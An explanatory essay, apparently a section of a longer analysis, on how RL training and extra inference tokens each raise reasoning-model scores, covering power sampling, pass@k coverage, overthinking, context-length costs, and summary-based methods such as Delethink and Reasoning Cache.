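Cleverer sampling methods get better answers from a base model. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses the extra tokens to rewrite the answer rather than lengthen it. A language model assigns every possible answer a probability p, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The paper's method, power sampling, is designed to draw answers in proportion to p⁴ instead of p, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

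Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make output less random, has a similar effect on each token but ignores the continuations that could follow it. Suppose one opening leads to a single continuation with probability 0.4, and another leads to three continuations with probability 0.2 each. If we use squares instead of fourth powers to keep the numbers simple, power sampling squares the probability of each continuation and adds the results for each opening. This gives weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, which favors the first opening. A low temperature squares each opening's total probability, which gives 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36 and favors the second.

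No program can calculate p⁴ for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it:

1. The model adds a block of 192 tokens to its answer.
2. The program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program keeps the new version with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two values of p⁴, corrected for how readily the model produces each version.
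4. After ten attempted rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

For an answer of T tokens, this takes about 10T / (4 × 192) times as many tokens as writing it once. With an average answer of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times as many.

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. An RL-trained version scored 78.5%. Most of the base model's improvement came from the lower temperature, which takes no extra compute, and power sampling's extra tokens added 5.8 points. If 3.5 Sonnet also gained about 6 points from extra inference, the Shapley value would split its 34 points evenly. That would match Ho and Berg's conclusion, but only by coincidence, since the models and methods are different.

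The RL model in this experiment beat the low-temperature base model by 9.5 points, though its responses averaged only 671 tokens, against 600 for the base model. RL can therefore produce a substantial boost without a long chain of thought.

The benefit of power sampling seems to disappear on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised three base models' scores on MATH-500 by 2 to 4 points, which was 18% to 27% of the gain from RL. On the AIME, neither of the two Qwen models they tested improved consistently. The share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12% to 22%.

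Later methods of power sampling reach similar accuracy in much less time. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a speed-up of 7 to 40 times, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports one of up to 12.6 times. These methods reduce the time needed to reach a given x, but they don't make x much larger.

#### Letting the RL model guide the base model

The base model does far better when an RL-trained model supplies the next token at a few points. Zhang and colleagues ran both models side by side (fourth row of the table above). Where the models' most probable next tokens differed, the program used the RL model's token, and the base model wrote everything else. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Using the base model's own most probable token at those points, after the same "Alright" opening, recovered only 14.7%.

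Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, give the base model less specific guidance. They sorted a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that makes the model more likely to take that step. When the two models disagree about the next token, a classifier uses the reasoning model's activity to choose a kind of step, and the program nudges the base model towards it.

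These hybrids closed about 76% of the gap on average across four pairs of base and RL-trained models and three sets of maths problems, while nudging about 5% to 12% of tokens. Nudging in random directions made the results worse than the base model's. The method closed only 11% of the gap for models that had learned by imitating another model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitation also teaches new ones.

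That conclusion is plausible for these models, but we can't determine x from the hybrids. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the RL-trained model chose 4% of the tokens, or about 250 in an average answer. Those choices lengthened the average answer from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the RL model's 6,504. They also produced most of the extra accuracy, so it is hard to credit RL and longer thinking separately.

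Venhoff and colleagues allowed only 2,048 tokens per answer, so their results provide little evidence about very long chains of reasoning. The hybrids built from their 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models also closed only 50% to 60% of the gap on the two harder problem sets.

### Whether RL widens what a model can solve

Extra inference compute can also be used to make separate attempts at a problem. If a base model, given enough attempts, solves everything its RL-trained version can, RL has only reduced the number of attempts needed. If the base model still can't solve some of those problems, part of the gain from RL can't be matched by using more tokens, as Epoch AI argued in its reply to Ord.

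Yue, Chen and colleagues started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). As Cheng and colleagues summarise it, RL-trained models did better than base models with a few attempts but had lower coverage with many. *ProRL* (2025), however, reported that prolonged RL training widened coverage.

Cheng and colleagues found both patterns. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same maths problems and sampled 1,024 answers to each test problem:

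| Benchmark and model | Pass@1, before and after RL | Pass@1,024, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen | 73.0% to 87.1% | 97.8% to 96.6% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen | 15.7% to 33.5% | 90.0% to 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen | 12.0% to 24.0% | 76.7% to 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, Gemma | 18.1% to 20.5% | 66.7% to 60.0% |
| BoxNet, Qwen | 3.8% to 9.9% | 34.0% to 51.0% |

The base model rarely solves BoxNet, a task from the Reasoning Gym collection. Coverage on BoxNet rose substantially even though the training problems were all maths. Most of the declines in coverage were on maths benchmarks, where it was already high.

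The AIME results are weak evidence in either direction. Each year's test has 30 problems, so every change in AIME coverage in the table amounts to two problems. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Some of the models' rare successes are surely luck, even though models don't guess at random. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, who found that checking the reasoning as well as the answer can change the comparison.

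Wider coverage doesn't prove that RL has taught a new skill, either. Suppose RL raises a model's chance of solving a problem on one attempt from 0.02% to 0.2%. The model's chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts then rises from 19% to 87%, even though it could solve the problem before RL. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can widen or narrow coverage just by making existing strategies more or less common.

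Each model also answered each of 240 questions 16 times. The base model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question, and the RL model used 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. RL had clearly changed which strategies the model tended to use, but 16 answers are too few to show that the base model would never use those strategies.

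The results for small numbers of attempts are more useful for comparing RL with inference. In all four Qwen rows, the RL model's pass@1 is within about a point of the base model's pass@4, which is 32.3% on the 2024 AIME. In these rows, RL improved accuracy about as much as giving the base model four attempts would, provided that something could pick out the correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same exchange rate between RL and extra attempts in smaller models. In their larger test, the base model solved 20.8% of problems within four attempts, and the RL model solved 19.8% in one. The four attempts use about 13,000 tokens, while the RL model's single, longer answer uses about 6,500. So RL halved the tokens needed and removed the need for a checker to pick out the correct attempt. With 256 attempts each, both models solved about 61%. The hybrid that borrows the RL model's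 tokens reached 67.5%, so improving individual decisions doesn't have to reduce variety.

### Removing the chain of thought

Researchers can also test models with no chain of thought. If a newer model does better when it has to answer immediately, longer thinking can't be the reason. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has measured models' time horizons this way.

Epoch AI says that reasoning ability within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, appears to be growing exponentially. It adds that RL doesn't seem to be driving this growth, which may instead depend on larger models. If this is right, better pretraining can be the main reason a newer reasoning model beats an older one at the same reasoning length, and someone who simply compared the two would wrongly credit RL.

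Turning off a model's thinking mode can't replace this test. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B still wrote 4,062 tokens per AIME 2024 problem with thinking off and scored 24%. With thinking on, it wrote 11,394 tokens and scored 63%. That is a slope of about 87 points per tenfold increase in tokens, nearly three times o1's. The switch probably changes how the model works as well as how much it writes, so we can't attribute all of the 39-point difference to length.

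Even a true test without a chain of thought measures the effect of training only when T is close to zero, whereas 3.5 Sonnet already wrote out some of its working. Such a test also can't show whether RL makes the 20,000th token more useful.

### What else changes between two models

Public comparisons rarely hold everything else fixed, and the errors don't all point in the same direction.

| Difference between the models | Likely effect on the estimated split |
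|---|---|
| A better starting model | Raises scores at every length, so RL gets too much credit |
| Newer or better training data | Usually does the same, but reasoning examples in the older model's data can hide some of RL's contribution |
| A different scaffold (the software that gives the model tools, prompts and retries) | Can raise the score and the token count together, so either part may get too much credit |
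| Different sampling settings | Too much randomness can lower the base model's score, so RL gets too much credit |
| A limit that cuts answers short | Lowers scores at short lengths, so longer thinking gets too much credit |

Some of these errors can be larger than the effect under study. In Karan and Du's experiments, lowering the temperature raised the base model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, leaving it 9.5 points behind the RL model. An analyst who compared the two models without lowering the temperature would have credited RL with all 28.9 points.

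Ord warns that public data exaggerate the RL boost, and he is probably right when the RL-trained model began from a better starting model. But earlier exposure to reasoning data and abruptly shortened answers both make the estimate too low, so his figures aren't a reliable upper limit on what RL contributed.

### The experiment that would settle it

A developer could measure the missing scores by testing several stages of one training run at several lengths:

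1. Choose a base model whose training data contains no output from reasoning models.
2. Train it by RL and save a copy at the start, then after 1, 10 and 100 units of RL compute.
3. Test every copy at average lengths of 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 tokens, using the same problems, prompts and tools. Choose the best sampling settings for each copy on separate problems.
4. At each length, use the method that gets the best score from that copy. A trained model could follow a length instruction, while the base model might do better with rewriting or voting.
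5. Repeat the RL with different length limits, because a model that has practised only short chains may be bad at long ones.

The first four steps give 16 scores for each training run. If each copy's scores fall on a line when plotted against the logarithm of length, parallel lines mean that RL adds the same number of points at every length, so the order in which the two gains are counted doesn't matter. If the lines spread apart as length grows, extra tokens raise the score more after RL, and any single split needs an arbitrary rule for dividing the joint gain.

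Measuring the interaction requires a fairly large test set. With one attempt at each of 30 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. The interaction term combines four such scores, so its standard error would be about 18 points if the errors were independent. With 500 problems, that falls to about 4.5 points, and using the same problems for all four scores should reduce it further.

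Outside researchers could run much of this experiment on open models. Cheng and colleagues have already tested Qwen3-14B at many stages of RL, though without holding answer length fixed. Results from a model of that size might not carry over to the largest models, and only the developers have intermediate copies of those.

The interaction may also be weaker between two reasoning models than between a base model and its first reasoning version. Ord notes that, on the ARC-AGI leaderboard, the slope of score against inference usually seems to stay the same from one generation to the next. Suppose two models have parallel lines that rise 20 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, and the newer model scores 10 points higher at the same token count. If it also writes three times as many tokens, it gains another 9.5 points, and the split is the same whichever gain is counted first. But if the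 older model's line has already levelled off at that length, it can't use the extra tokens, and the split depends on the order.

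## How long a chain of thought keeps helping

When one model makes one attempt, longer thinking can raise the score steadily, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MATH level 5. It can also stop helping, as it did for Claude Opus 5 on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, or make results worse, as it did when Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to insert "Wait" into a base model's answers.

Longer chains can also help a model at first and then hurt it. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, cite several studies in which accuracy on maths and logic problems falls, or goes up and down, as chains get longer. This suggests there is a best length. Researchers call stopping short of it underthinking and going past it overthinking.

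### Why extra thinking can stop helping or do harm

A simple calculation shows how the same habit can help on some problems and hurt on others. Suppose a model has settled on an answer and keeps reviewing it. Each review corrects a wrong answer with probability g and spoils a right one with probability h. If p is the chance that the answer is right before a review, the chance afterwards is

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)g.

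With enough reviews this settles at g / (g + h), wherever it started. If g is 10% and h is 2%, the limit is 83%:

| Reviews | Harder problems, 60% right at first | Easier problems, 95% right at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 95% |
| 5 | 71% | 89% |
| 10 | 77% | 87% |
| 20 | 82% | 84% |
| 50 | 83% | 83% |

Further reviews can't push the score past the limit, but a model that is better at telling right answers from wrong ones has a higher limit. Halving h to 1% raises the limit to 91%. In real models, g and h vary, and the models usually stop when they seem confident. Stopping then protects their answers to easy questions, and forcing them to continue removes that protection.

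### Thinking for longer than in training

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) asks whether the plateau comes at the longest chain the model practised during training. Suppose a developer trains a model by RL with chains of up to 100,000 tokens. The model might gain nothing from thinking beyond that length, or it might keep improving at a million tokens. Tillman calls improvement beyond the training length "compute extrapolation". He thinks there is fairly good evidence that o1 and R1 didn't have it, and that developers began to master it only around late 2025, perhaps only in some domains.

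His definition has to deal with outliers, since a single enormous training task would raise the maximum without teaching the model much. He therefore sets the boundary at N, chosen so that tasks using no more than N account for 99% of the training compute. He then describes extrapolation by two numbers:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which the score stops rising.
- The slope is the gain beyond N as a fraction of what the earlier curve would predict.

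If a model scores 60% at N and had been gaining 20 points with every tenfold increase in compute, extending that trend gives 80% at 10N. If it actually scored 70% there, the slope would be 0.5, because it gained 10 points instead of the expected 20. If the score stopped rising at 20N, the ceiling would be 20, expressed as a multiple of N.

Some of the results above are consistent with a limit set by training. The gains from budget forcing in *s1* flattened after six continuations, and R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled its length limit. But DeepSeek raised the limit during training, so the model could also train at the new length. A test of extrapolation has to raise the limit only at test time. Outsiders can do this, but they don't know how much compute each training task used, so they can't tell what N is.

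Tillman expects higher ceilings in domains such as maths and hacking, where a model can recognise small steps forward. If he is right, the point at which performance plateaus on one benchmark is a poor predictor of where it will plateau on another. Extrapolation would also make it harder to test for dangerous abilities, because a model that looks safe at the evaluator's compute budget might be much more capable for someone who uses 100 times as much.

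Most published curves also stop short of the lengths current models can reach. GPT-5.6 Sol has a context window of a million tokens. Ord guesses that the slope falls slightly once a chain exceeds the window and the model has to work from a compressed version of the chain.

### Longer chains and harder questions

Models write more on hard questions, so long chains can look harmful when they aren't. If a model got 90% of easy questions right using 2,000 tokens each and 30% of hard ones right using 20,000, its accuracy would drop steeply with length, even if cutting the long chains short would make it get every hard question wrong.

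In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) held difficulty fixed by comparing longer and shorter answers to the same question. They collected at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Sorting GPQA questions by average chain length in effect sorted them by difficulty, so they also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer and shorter halves were about equally accurate. On SWE-bench, they split the attempts by the number of actions the model took, and again the scores hardly differed.

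This is good evidence against long chains usually being bad in themselves. It's weaker evidence that the extra tokens achieve nothing. *Re²* found that some chains are long because they began badly and the model had to recover. If those chains end up as accurate as the short ones, the extra tokens may have made up for the bad start.

The longer answers did differ in how consistent their mistakes were. Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into bias, the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance, the tendency to make different ones. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

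On a question with four options, where A is correct, two models might each choose A 40% of the time. The first picks B in all its other attempts, while the second spreads them equally over B, C and D. If we measure error by squared differences, error-incoherence is 0.4 for the first model and 0.6 for the second. They are equally accurate on a single attempt, but a majority vote over many attempts would almost always be wrong for the first model and right for the second.

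Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half of the answers on both benchmarks. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget reduced it, but by much less than the difference between the halves. So comparing longer answers with shorter ones doesn't show the effect of a larger budget. Inserting "Wait" is a different intervention from raising the budget, because it makes the model continue when it would have stopped.

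These results also suggest that when a model's long chains of thought end in mistakes that vary between attempts, making several attempts may help more than extending the chain further. Hägele and colleagues found that combining attempts reduced error-incoherence.

### What larger problems demand

Laber and colleagues used problems whose size they could control. In one task, the model had to add between 2 and 500 whole numbers, each between 0 and 100. The other tasks were checking whether brackets are properly nested, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. For each task, they generated 100 problems of each size.

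They tested five models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, all from a family that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's answers. Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with problem size:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) exp(−n / ν).

Here p₀ is the accuracy on an imaginary problem of size zero, p∞ is the level that accuracy approaches on very large problems, and ν sets how quickly it falls. In the addition task, ν was 26.4 for the smallest model and 363.5 for the largest. If we assume for simplicity that p₀ is 100% and p∞ is zero, those values imply the following accuracies:

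| Numbers to add | 1.5 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 97% |
| 50 | 15% | 87% |
| 100 | 2% | 76% |
| 200 | 0.05% | 58% |
| 500 | almost 0% | 25% |

Accuracy would fall in just this way if each extra number added the same independent risk of a mistake that makes the sum wrong. That risk would be about 3.7% per number for the smallest model and 0.27% for the largest. Doubling the length of the list would then square the chance of getting the sum right, so a 76% chance would become 58%.

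The models wrote more on larger problems. Among correct answers, length grew as a power law, so each doubling of problem size multiplied the number of tokens by about the same factor. But accuracy still fell, because most of those tokens went to the extra steps. To keep accuracy constant on a list twice as long, the model would also have to halve its risk of error per number. Extra tokens can lower that risk only if the model uses them to check its work and is good at finding its mistakes.

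The number of full attempts needed to get one correct answer rises very quickly as the problem gets longer. On the simplified curve, the smallest model needs an average of 44 attempts to add 100 numbers correctly and about 2,000 to add 200.

Using a larger model takes far less compute. In the addition task, ν grew as the number of parameters to the power of 0.69, so a model with twice as many parameters could handle lists about 1.6 times as long at the same accuracy. A list twice as long therefore needs a model about 2.7 times as large. The 95% credible interval for the exponent runs from 0.53 to 0.85, which puts that factor between 2.3 and 3.7. Laber and colleagues found little evidence that larger models' correct answers were shorter than those of smaller models. Each token also takes more compute in a larger model, so a list twice as long needs more than 2.7 times as much compute in total.

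Longer thinking therefore seems to be a poor substitute for a better model on this kind of problem. But the experiment didn't fix how much each model wrote, so it doesn't measure what a given model would gain from a larger token budget. The models also differed in more than size, because DeepSeek built the 70-billion-parameter model from Llama and the others from Qwen.

It's also unclear how well the result carries over to stronger models and more ordinary work. One slip ruins a long sum, but a programmer can run tests, find a mistake and fix it. A model that can write a short program could add 500 numbers almost as easily as 10. The exponential fall is most worrying for long tasks where mistakes are hard to notice.

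### Ten times the tokens and ten times the time

People also need more time for larger tasks, and nobody takes that as a sign that human thinking scales badly. In autumn 2026, Ord asked whether an AI gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person does from ten times the time.

METR's chart for GPT-5 plots time horizon against the cost of the work, for people and for several AI agents. Ord points out that the human line is bound to be fairly straight, because human time defines the vertical axis and an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. The agents' curves all show diminishing returns, and eventually more spending stops raising their time horizons.

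*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) gives a more favourable account of the part before the plateau, in which chains get longer because the tasks are larger. A larger software project requires more code, which takes more tokens to write. Over some range, an agent's token use should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the length of task it can do, as a person's hours do, so its cost stays at the same fraction of the human cost.

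Beyond that range, the post's author expects much worse returns, and guesses that in domains where answers are easy to check, eight times the inference compute might double the time horizon. At that rate, time horizon grows as the cube root of compute, so ten times the tokens would multiply it by about 2.2, and 1,000 times the tokens would multiply it by ten. An agent could then keep benefiting from more tokens and still fall far behind a person who is given more time.

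*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, a further analysis of METR's data, examines whether agents' longer time horizons have come from disproportionate spending. It divides the average cost of an AI's successful attempts at a task by the cost of having a person do it. This ratio, measured at each model's 50% time horizon, hasn't increased across successive leading models. Among the tasks models complete, the ratio is no higher for long tasks than for short ones.

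The author also caps what the AI may spend on each task. Even with a cap of 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months. That cap allows the AI $25 for a day's work that an engineer would charge $800 to do.

This is strong evidence against the view that time horizons have grown mainly because agents spend more and more relative to people, but it doesn't contradict the plateaus in METR's chart. The cost ratio includes only successful attempts, so it can't show how much more an agent would have had to spend on the tasks it failed. A new model can also have a longer time horizon than the last at the same relative cost, even if neither gains much from a bigger budget. The author accepts that more spending might lengthen time horizons further, but argues that this would add to the existing trend.

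The cost ratio is also in dollars, so it could stay flat if agents used more tokens while each token became cheaper. But dollars put people and agents on the same scale, and METR (2026) calls them the more natural unit for comparing what the two spend.

METR also notes that if an agent's human-equivalent time horizon were stable across tasks, we could use it to predict the agent's performance on a new task without a test. We could use a stable exchange rate between tokens and human hours in the same way. But if Tillman is right that extra thinking helps more where progress is easy to recognise, that rate will be much better for proving theorems than for work whose quality is hard to judge.

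## How context length limits thinking

Each token in a chain of thought takes slightly more computation and memory to generate than the one before it, because the model computes each token from everything already in its context. The increase is negligible for short chains, but at the lengths current models can reach, it makes inference compute grow much faster than the number of tokens.

### Why later tokens cost more

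Models refer back through a process called attention. Each layer of the model turns every token into a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. To write the next token, the layer compares the latest query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and uses the matches to decide how much of each token's value to mix into its output. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software keeps them in memory instead of calculating them again. Engineers call this store the KV cache. It grows with every token:

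bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number.

The factor of 2 accounts for each token having both a key and a value. A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel, and the head dimension is the number of numbers in each key or value. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens need about 330 GB, which exceeds the combined 320 GB of memory on four 80 GB H100 chips.

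The computation grows faster than the memory. The model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a chain of N tokens takes about N²/2 comparisons, and a chain ten times as long takes 100 times as many. The rest of the computation is the same for every token. Suppose the model above has 70 billion parameters and 64 query heads, with groups of query heads sharing keys and values. Each token then takes about 140 billion operations outside attention, plus about 2.6 million for every earlier token it is compared with. Attention therefore accounts for more than half of the computation per token once the context exceeds about 53,000 tokens.

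If this model runs on eight H100s, its parameters take up 140 GB of the 640 GB, which leaves 500 GB for the caches of all the users it is serving:

| Length of chain | KV cache | Chains that fit at once | Compute for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 3.3 GB | 152 | 1 |
| 100,000 tokens | 33 GB | 15 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 328 GB | 1 | 948 |

Serving fewer chains at once wastes chip time, because the chips have to read the same parameters from memory whether they are working on one chain or 150. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a busy server's output per second falls in inverse proportion to chain length. A chain ten times as long would then take about 100 times as much chip time.

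This makes the returns to very long thinking worse than a chart of score against tokens suggests. If a score rises 30 points with every tenfold increase in tokens, and that increase takes 100 times the compute, the score rises only 15 points with every tenfold increase in compute.

### The advertised window and the usable one

Most frontier models now have context windows of about a million tokens. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives these limits:

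| Model | Context window | Maximum output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.05 million | 128,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million | 128,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 million | About 64,000 by default, up to 1 million with a long-decoding option |

Open-weight models have caught up on context length. Kimi K3.1 Pro also has a million-token window, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

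For a single chain of thought, the output limit usually matters more than the context window, because thinking tokens count as output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output, so one response can fill only about an eighth of the window with thinking. An agent can fill the rest over many responses, because its earlier output is fed back as input.

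A model may also accept a million tokens without reasoning well over all of them. The software developer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% at lengths of 512,000 to a million tokens on OpenAI's eight-needle test, in which a model has to pick out the right passage from several similar ones. But on GraphWalks, which tests reasoning over long texts, it scored only 71.8%, against 96.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* gives Gemini 4 Neon's GraphWalks score as 95.2% at lengths of 256,000 to a million tokens. These scores suggest that the best models can now use most of their windows for reading. They don't show that a model can write a useful chain of thought that long, because both tests supply the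 text.

Smaller models can have context windows far longer than the answers they usually write. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, worked with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has a window of 262,144 tokens but finished 99% of its answers to a set of competition problems within 16,000. They think its developers trained it on outputs of up to about that length and meant the rest of the window for long inputs.

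Training on longer chains runs into the same memory limit as serving them, because RL samples many answers at once and each needs its own cache. The training software then has to process every chain again to update the parameters, and the attention computation in that step also grows with the square of the chain's length. Wu and colleagues could not reliably run RL with outputs longer than 32,000 tokens. Microsoft AI reached 128,000 tokens by raising its limit in stages.

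### Cheaper attention

Sparse attention can fit more thinking into memory by having each token refer back to only some of the earlier ones, such as the latest 4,000. If 60 of the 80 layers in the example worked this way, the cache for a million tokens would shrink from 328 GB to about 83 GB. Compression can save a similar amount, for instance by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16. Other methods drop the tokens that seem to contribute least.

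These reductions are large, but longer chains still require more computation. In the 20 layers that still use full attention, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a chain ten times as long takes 100 times as many.

Linear attention removes the growth, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the chain gets. It compares tokens in a simpler way that lets each head add every new key and value to a running total instead of storing them separately. In the example, the total for one head would be a grid of 128 × 128 numbers, taking as much memory as the keys and values of 64 tokens. But a total of fixed size can't preserve every detail of a million tokens. Aghajohari and colleagues noted in October 2025 that the leading models still used full attention in at least some layers, so their computation still grew with the square of the length.

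### Reasoning in chunks

Aghajohari and colleagues leave the model's design alone and limit how much of its own reasoning it can see. Their method, Delethink, works like this:

1. The model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens.
2. The software clears the context, keeping only the question, the first hundred tokens of reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the latest 4,000.
3. The model continues for up to another 4,000 tokens, and the software repeats the reset until the model answers or reaches a limit.

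They call a model that works this way a "Markovian thinker", after the mathematical term for a process whose next step depends only on its current state. RL trains the model to write whatever it will need later in the part of its text that is kept after the reset.

With chunks of C tokens, a chain of N tokens takes roughly N × C comparisons instead of N²/2, or about a sixth as many at 96,000 tokens. The total saving is smaller because the model has to process the carried-over tokens twice. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to think for an average of 96,000 tokens would take 7 months on one H100 with Delethink and 27 months without it. For chains shorter than about 32,000 tokens, Delethink can need more compute.

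Despite its shorter context, the Delethink model matched or beat a model trained by ordinary RL on competition maths when both were trained with a limit of 24,000 tokens. It also kept improving when the limit rose to 128,000 tokens at test time, while the ordinary model levelled off near its training length. In Tillman's terms, the Delethink model had a ceiling of at least five times its training length. It probably kept improving because its context never grows longer than those it trained on, however many chunks it writes.

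Aghajohari and colleagues didn't have the compute to train a large model this way, but they tested larger models without extra training. With chunks of 16,000 tokens, GPT-OSS 120B kept nearly all of its usual accuracy on maths and science questions. Crosswords were harder, because a reset can delete words the model has already found.

### Summarising and continuing

Wu and colleagues' method, Reasoning Cache, replaces the fixed carry-over with a summary. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, and discards the reasoning. It then starts another round with only the question and the summary, often by checking the earlier result or trying a different approach. Over twelve rounds, the model can reason for up to 192,000 tokens while its context never grows much beyond 16,000. This takes about a twelfth of the attention computation that a single run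 of the same length would need.

They tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as released, after ordinary RL, and after RL that specifically trained it to reason from summaries. The rows with Reasoning Cache allow 192,000 tokens on the HMMT, a maths competition, and 256,000 on the other two benchmarks:

| Model and method | HMMT, November 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad maths) | FrontierScience |
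|---|---|---|---|
| As released, one chain of up to 16,000 tokens | 39.8% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| As released, with Reasoning Cache | 56.7% | 46.3% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary RL, one chain of up to 32,000 tokens | 48.3% | 42.1% | 21.5% |
| Ordinary RL, with Reasoning Cache | 60.2% | 53.4% | 33.5% |
| RL on summaries, with Reasoning Cache | 66.3% | 58.0% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, one chain of up to 81,000 tokens | 62.5% | 53.8% | 25.7% |

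The released model, which would otherwise have stopped at 16,000 tokens, gained 17 points on the HMMT when given 12 times the token budget, without any new training. That is about 16 points per tenfold increase. Wu and colleagues also report a rise from 40% to nearly 70% when the budget reaches 512,000 tokens. The 40% appears to be the released model's score, so this larger gain combines the effects of RL and longer thinking.

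The first four rows come close to the set of four scores that nobody has published for Claude. On the HMMT, ordinary RL adds 8.5 points with a single chain and 3.5 with Reasoning Cache. On IMO-AnswerBench, it adds about 1 point with a single chain and 7 with Reasoning Cache. So RL and longer thinking partly replace each other on the HMMT and reinforce each other on IMO-AnswerBench. I wouldn't give this difference much weight, because the HMMT has only 30 problems and the single chains had different limits.

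Some of the gains came on problems that repeated short attempts had failed to solve. Wu and colleagues collected problems that the released model got wrong in all of 256 attempts. With Reasoning Cache and 16 attempts of 256,000 tokens each, it solved 20% of them at least once, and the model trained on summaries solved nearly 35%. Sixteen attempts of that length use about as many tokens as 256 attempts of 16,000. (Another 256 short attempts would probably have solved a few of these problems too, because the selection favoured problems on which the model had been unlucky.)

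Training on summaries takes relatively little compute because each chain stays short. Ordinary RL on chains of 192,000 tokens would take about 60 times as much attention compute per problem, according to Wu and colleagues' formulas.

But the summary has to keep the right information. Accuracy fell when summaries were very short and when the model carried over its full reasoning instead of a summary. Wu and colleagues expect the method to do badly on problems that require searching through many possibilities, because the summary would have to list everything the model had already tried.

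### Compaction and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores

Agents have used the same idea, called compaction. When an agent's conversation gets too long, the software summarises it, and the agent continues from the summary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how much this can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules an agent has to work out by playing, without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people.

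ARC Prize's official harness, the software that connects the model to the games, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under these conditions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the model scored 38.3% and used a sixth as many output tokens.

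ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger difference for a newer model. On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its hidden reasoning between actions and uses compaction.

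The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, but this doesn't explain the gap:

| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

At the same effort setting, the model always scored much higher and cost less with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. On games it solved with both, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. So the improvement didn't come from spending more on inference. We can't tell how much came from compaction and how much from keeping the reasoning, because both changed together. ARC Prize still treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between companies, since every model gets the same interface.

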